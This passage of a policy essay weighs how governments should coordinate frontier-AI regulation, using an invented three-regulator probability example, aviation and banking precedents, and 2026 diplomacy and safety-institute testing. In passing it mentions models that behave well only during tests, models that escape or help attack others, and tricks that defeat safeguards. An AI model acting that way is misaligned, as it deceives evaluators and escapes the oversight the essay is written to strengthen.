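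Regulators in poorer countries could also assign scarce staff to duties that hardly affect frontier models. Ferrer makes a version of this argument against copying the EU Act in the Philippines. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, even the EU's AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called its enforcement inadequate. If Bangladesh copied the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, some of the dozen or so officials in its planned data authority would have to review documents from companies in California and China that could safely ignore their questions. This problem is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the African and Asian bills are still too new to show how regulators would divide their time.

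### An invented example with three regulators

Suppose three regulators each test a new model with a hidden hazard, and each has a 0.7 probability of catching it. If their methods are independent, one regulator's failure does not make the others more likely to fail, but if their methods are identical, they all catch the hazard or all miss it.

| | Independent methods | Identical methods |
|---|---|---|
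| One objection stops the release everywhere | 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 | 0.7 |
| All three must object, because the developer can move to the weakest | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.7 |

When one objection is enough, the hazard gets through only if all three miss it. For independent methods, this happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so they stop the hazard with probability 0.973. When the developer can move, all three must catch the hazard to stop it, which independent methods do with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Identical methods stop it with probability 0.7 in both cases, so they are worse than independent ones in the first row and better in the second.

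The first row applies to dangers that somebody has to discover and that the developer can then fix for everyone. Examples are a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, unexpected skill at designing pathogens, or a tendency to behave well only during tests. The developer must also keep control of the model, as with a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, and must stand to lose too much by ignoring the regulator. The government of the developer's home country has the most power in these cases. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. It did not need any other government's agreement.

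The second row fits dangers that can start in any one country and reach the rest. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) in the most permissive country, it has in effect released the model in every country, because anyone can download a copy. The same applies if a company trains a model or uses it internally in a country without rules, and the model then escapes or helps the company attack others.

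In practice, regulators' methods are partly alike. If there is a 50% chance that all three use the same test for the hazard, the probabilities are halfway between the columns, about 0.84 when one objection is enough and 0.52 when all three must object. If the third country has copied the law but tests nothing, the other two still catch the hazard with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when one objection is enough. If the developer can move, all three must object, and the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0 = 0 even though the third country's law matches the others'.

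The example also shows a risk in mutual recognition. If every country accepts an approval from any of the three regulators, a developer with a dangerous model can apply to each in turn until one passes it, so the second row applies. If every country instead acts on any regulator's objection, the first row applies. With independent methods, recognising warnings instead of approvals raises the probability of catching the hazard from 0.343 to 0.973, much more than any rewording of the tests would.

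Governments may still hesitate to recognise each other's warnings, because regulators sometimes object to safe models. If each regulator wrongly objects to a safe model with probability 0.1, three independent regulators who can each stop a release will block 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of safe models, whereas three identical regulators will block 10%. A country that hosts a leading developer would bear most of the resulting losses.

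### Agreement on duties but not on methods

The example suggests that governments should agree on some parts of their rules and deliberately differ on others. If every country imposes a minimum duty, such as testing a model before release, developers gain less by moving to another country. Shared definitions and reporting duties let regulators learn what others have discovered. Regulators can still run different tests, and they will find more if they do.

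*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that uniform global standards are unrealistic while governments distrust each other. It recommends "interoperability over uniformity", meaning compatible procedures that governments can join up later as trust grows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere but does require attention to gaps between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth, a safety engineering principle of using several independent, overlapping safeguards so that if one fails, others still work. The report applies this principle to safeguards for AI systems, but the same reasoning holds for regulators.

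Sharing tests can easily make countries' evaluations less independent, however. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the UK's AI Security Institute for making its evaluation software, Inspect, available to everyone, since this shares testing capacity across countries, but sharing the software probably also spreads any blind spots it has. The safety institutes have already met one such problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the institutes' published joint tests, describes a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which the institutes used AI models to judge the results. These automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers, who were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring, and the exercise had no Indian member.

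Using different methods costs more than sharing them, and a small institute may be unable to develop its own. A sensible compromise might be for institutes to share a core of basic tests and each add some that reflect its own expertise or languages. The proposal for an IAEA-like body also includes some specialisation, with one institute focusing on how models work internally and another on biological risks.

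### Aviation and banking

Aviation has the longest record of combining shared minimum standards with mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum, but they may set stricter rules of their own. Flying has become far safer since then, though better aircraft and engines explain much of the improvement.

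When regulators rely on another country's approval, one regulator's mistake can spread, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator certified the aircraft in 2017, and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its judgement. It had missed the danger of a flight-control system that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Other regulators were still free to object, and China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. The European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

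Banking shows how a shared method can lead many institutions to make the same mistake. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from rich countries, agreed that banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule. Home loans had a weight of 50%, so $100 of them required $4 of capital (8% of $50). Under American rules from 2001, and later under the Committee's second accord, top-rated securities built from such loans could have a weight of 20%, which reduced the requirement to $1.60. Banks in several countries therefore had the same reason to hold the same securities, many of which lost value together in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The shared weights were only one of several causes.

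In response, the Committee kept the common floor but added a second, cruder measure so that it no longer relied on one method. Since the reforms of 2010, banks must also hold capital equal to at least 3% of their total exposure, whatever its supposed risk. That is $3 for the $100 of securities, almost twice the old requirement. Practice still varied under the uniform rules, and in 2014 the Committee judged the EU's version materially non-compliant.

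Countries have less basis for recognising each other's AI approvals than they do in aviation or banking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet reliability thresholds that engineers can measure, while computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. Models can also behave differently in tests than in use. A certificate based on today's tests would be much weaker evidence of safety than an airworthiness certificate, so countries have good reason to share warnings and test results first and recognise each other's approvals later.

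### Which countries matter

Developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The "notable" category includes some models that cost little more than $1 million to train, so the frontier is probably even more concentrated. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that American treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted the alert channel to bring more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

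If all the other countries adopted identical rules for frontier developers, few of those rules would have a developer at home to bind. Convergence among Kenya, Colombia and the Philippines would change little at the frontier even if their laws matched word for word. They and others can still affect frontier risks in several ways:

- **Chips.** The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. A buyer needs only one willing seller, so this is a case in which suppliers gain from having the same rule.
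- **Data centres.** A developer can train a model in a country that has no AI companies of its own. Governments that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, could require them to report very large training runs.
- **Markets.** A government can make rules for any model sold to its citizens, though only a large market such as the EU's gives it much leverage.
- **Votes.** Most members of the United Nations have no frontier developer, and they would have a say in any new institution created there.

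For most governments, copying the European duties on developers is a poor use of staff. They would contribute more by naming an office that can receive and pass on incident warnings, and by knowing what runs in their data centres. The OECD questionnaire covers incident reporting but not large training runs, so it would help only with the first.

### Diplomacy in 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European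 Commission signed it. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, but neither the United States nor China had signed.

The signatories do not have similar laws. Only eight of the first 20 countries belong to the EU and therefore apply the AI Act. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance, and Kenya's bill was still before parliament in June. Their leaders agreed on minimum standards and reporting but left the methods open. If the appeal succeeds, it would produce similar domestic rules, since companies will not have to test until a law requires it. Uuk reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

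Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 for a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. British law can hardly be the basis for the compact, because the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and the government has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This help could give countries without an institute real testing capacity for the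 first time, but it could also make many of them dependent on one institute's methods.

The Compact needs the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). The two countries' own talks have gone ahead without similar laws. China regulates AI partly to protect social stability, while the United States has no federal law on frontier models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and the incident channel, and plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. The United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they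 agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Cooperation among the safety institutes has produced the most practical work, and it did not depend on countries having similar laws either. Governments set up the institutes' international network in Seoul in May 2024. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of its ten members in three joint tests: a pilot, one on several languages and one on AI agents. In each test, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya moved from checking answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model itself. They found no such record for Canada either. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the division of work. It is unclear from the records whether either country preferred its role.

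If Kenya's parliament copied the AI Act, the country's institute would still need computing power and direct access to models before it could test anything independently. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get such access and lead at least one part of each exercise. In the example's terms, this, unlike copying a statute, would raise a regulator's chance of catching a hazard.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the network as frayed since the United States withdrew from joint testing, and the latest of the three published reports dates from July 2025. Other groups have started to take the network's place. On 9 November 2026, Finland joined governments, researchers and large AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Three days later, Britain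 and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing recognition among such middle powers that they need to work together.

So none of these efforts began with matching laws. Domestic law will matter more if governments try to keep their promises, because a government can share only the incident reports it receives. The EU and three American states have passed laws requiring such reports, while Britain still relies on companies to report voluntarily. For this purpose, a reporting duty in the few places that host frontier developers would be more useful than a complete AI act in 50 others.

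Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to compare texts and would probably adopt whichever was ready. If that were today's AI Act or California's law, they would also adopt its training-compute threshold, which developers can already get round.
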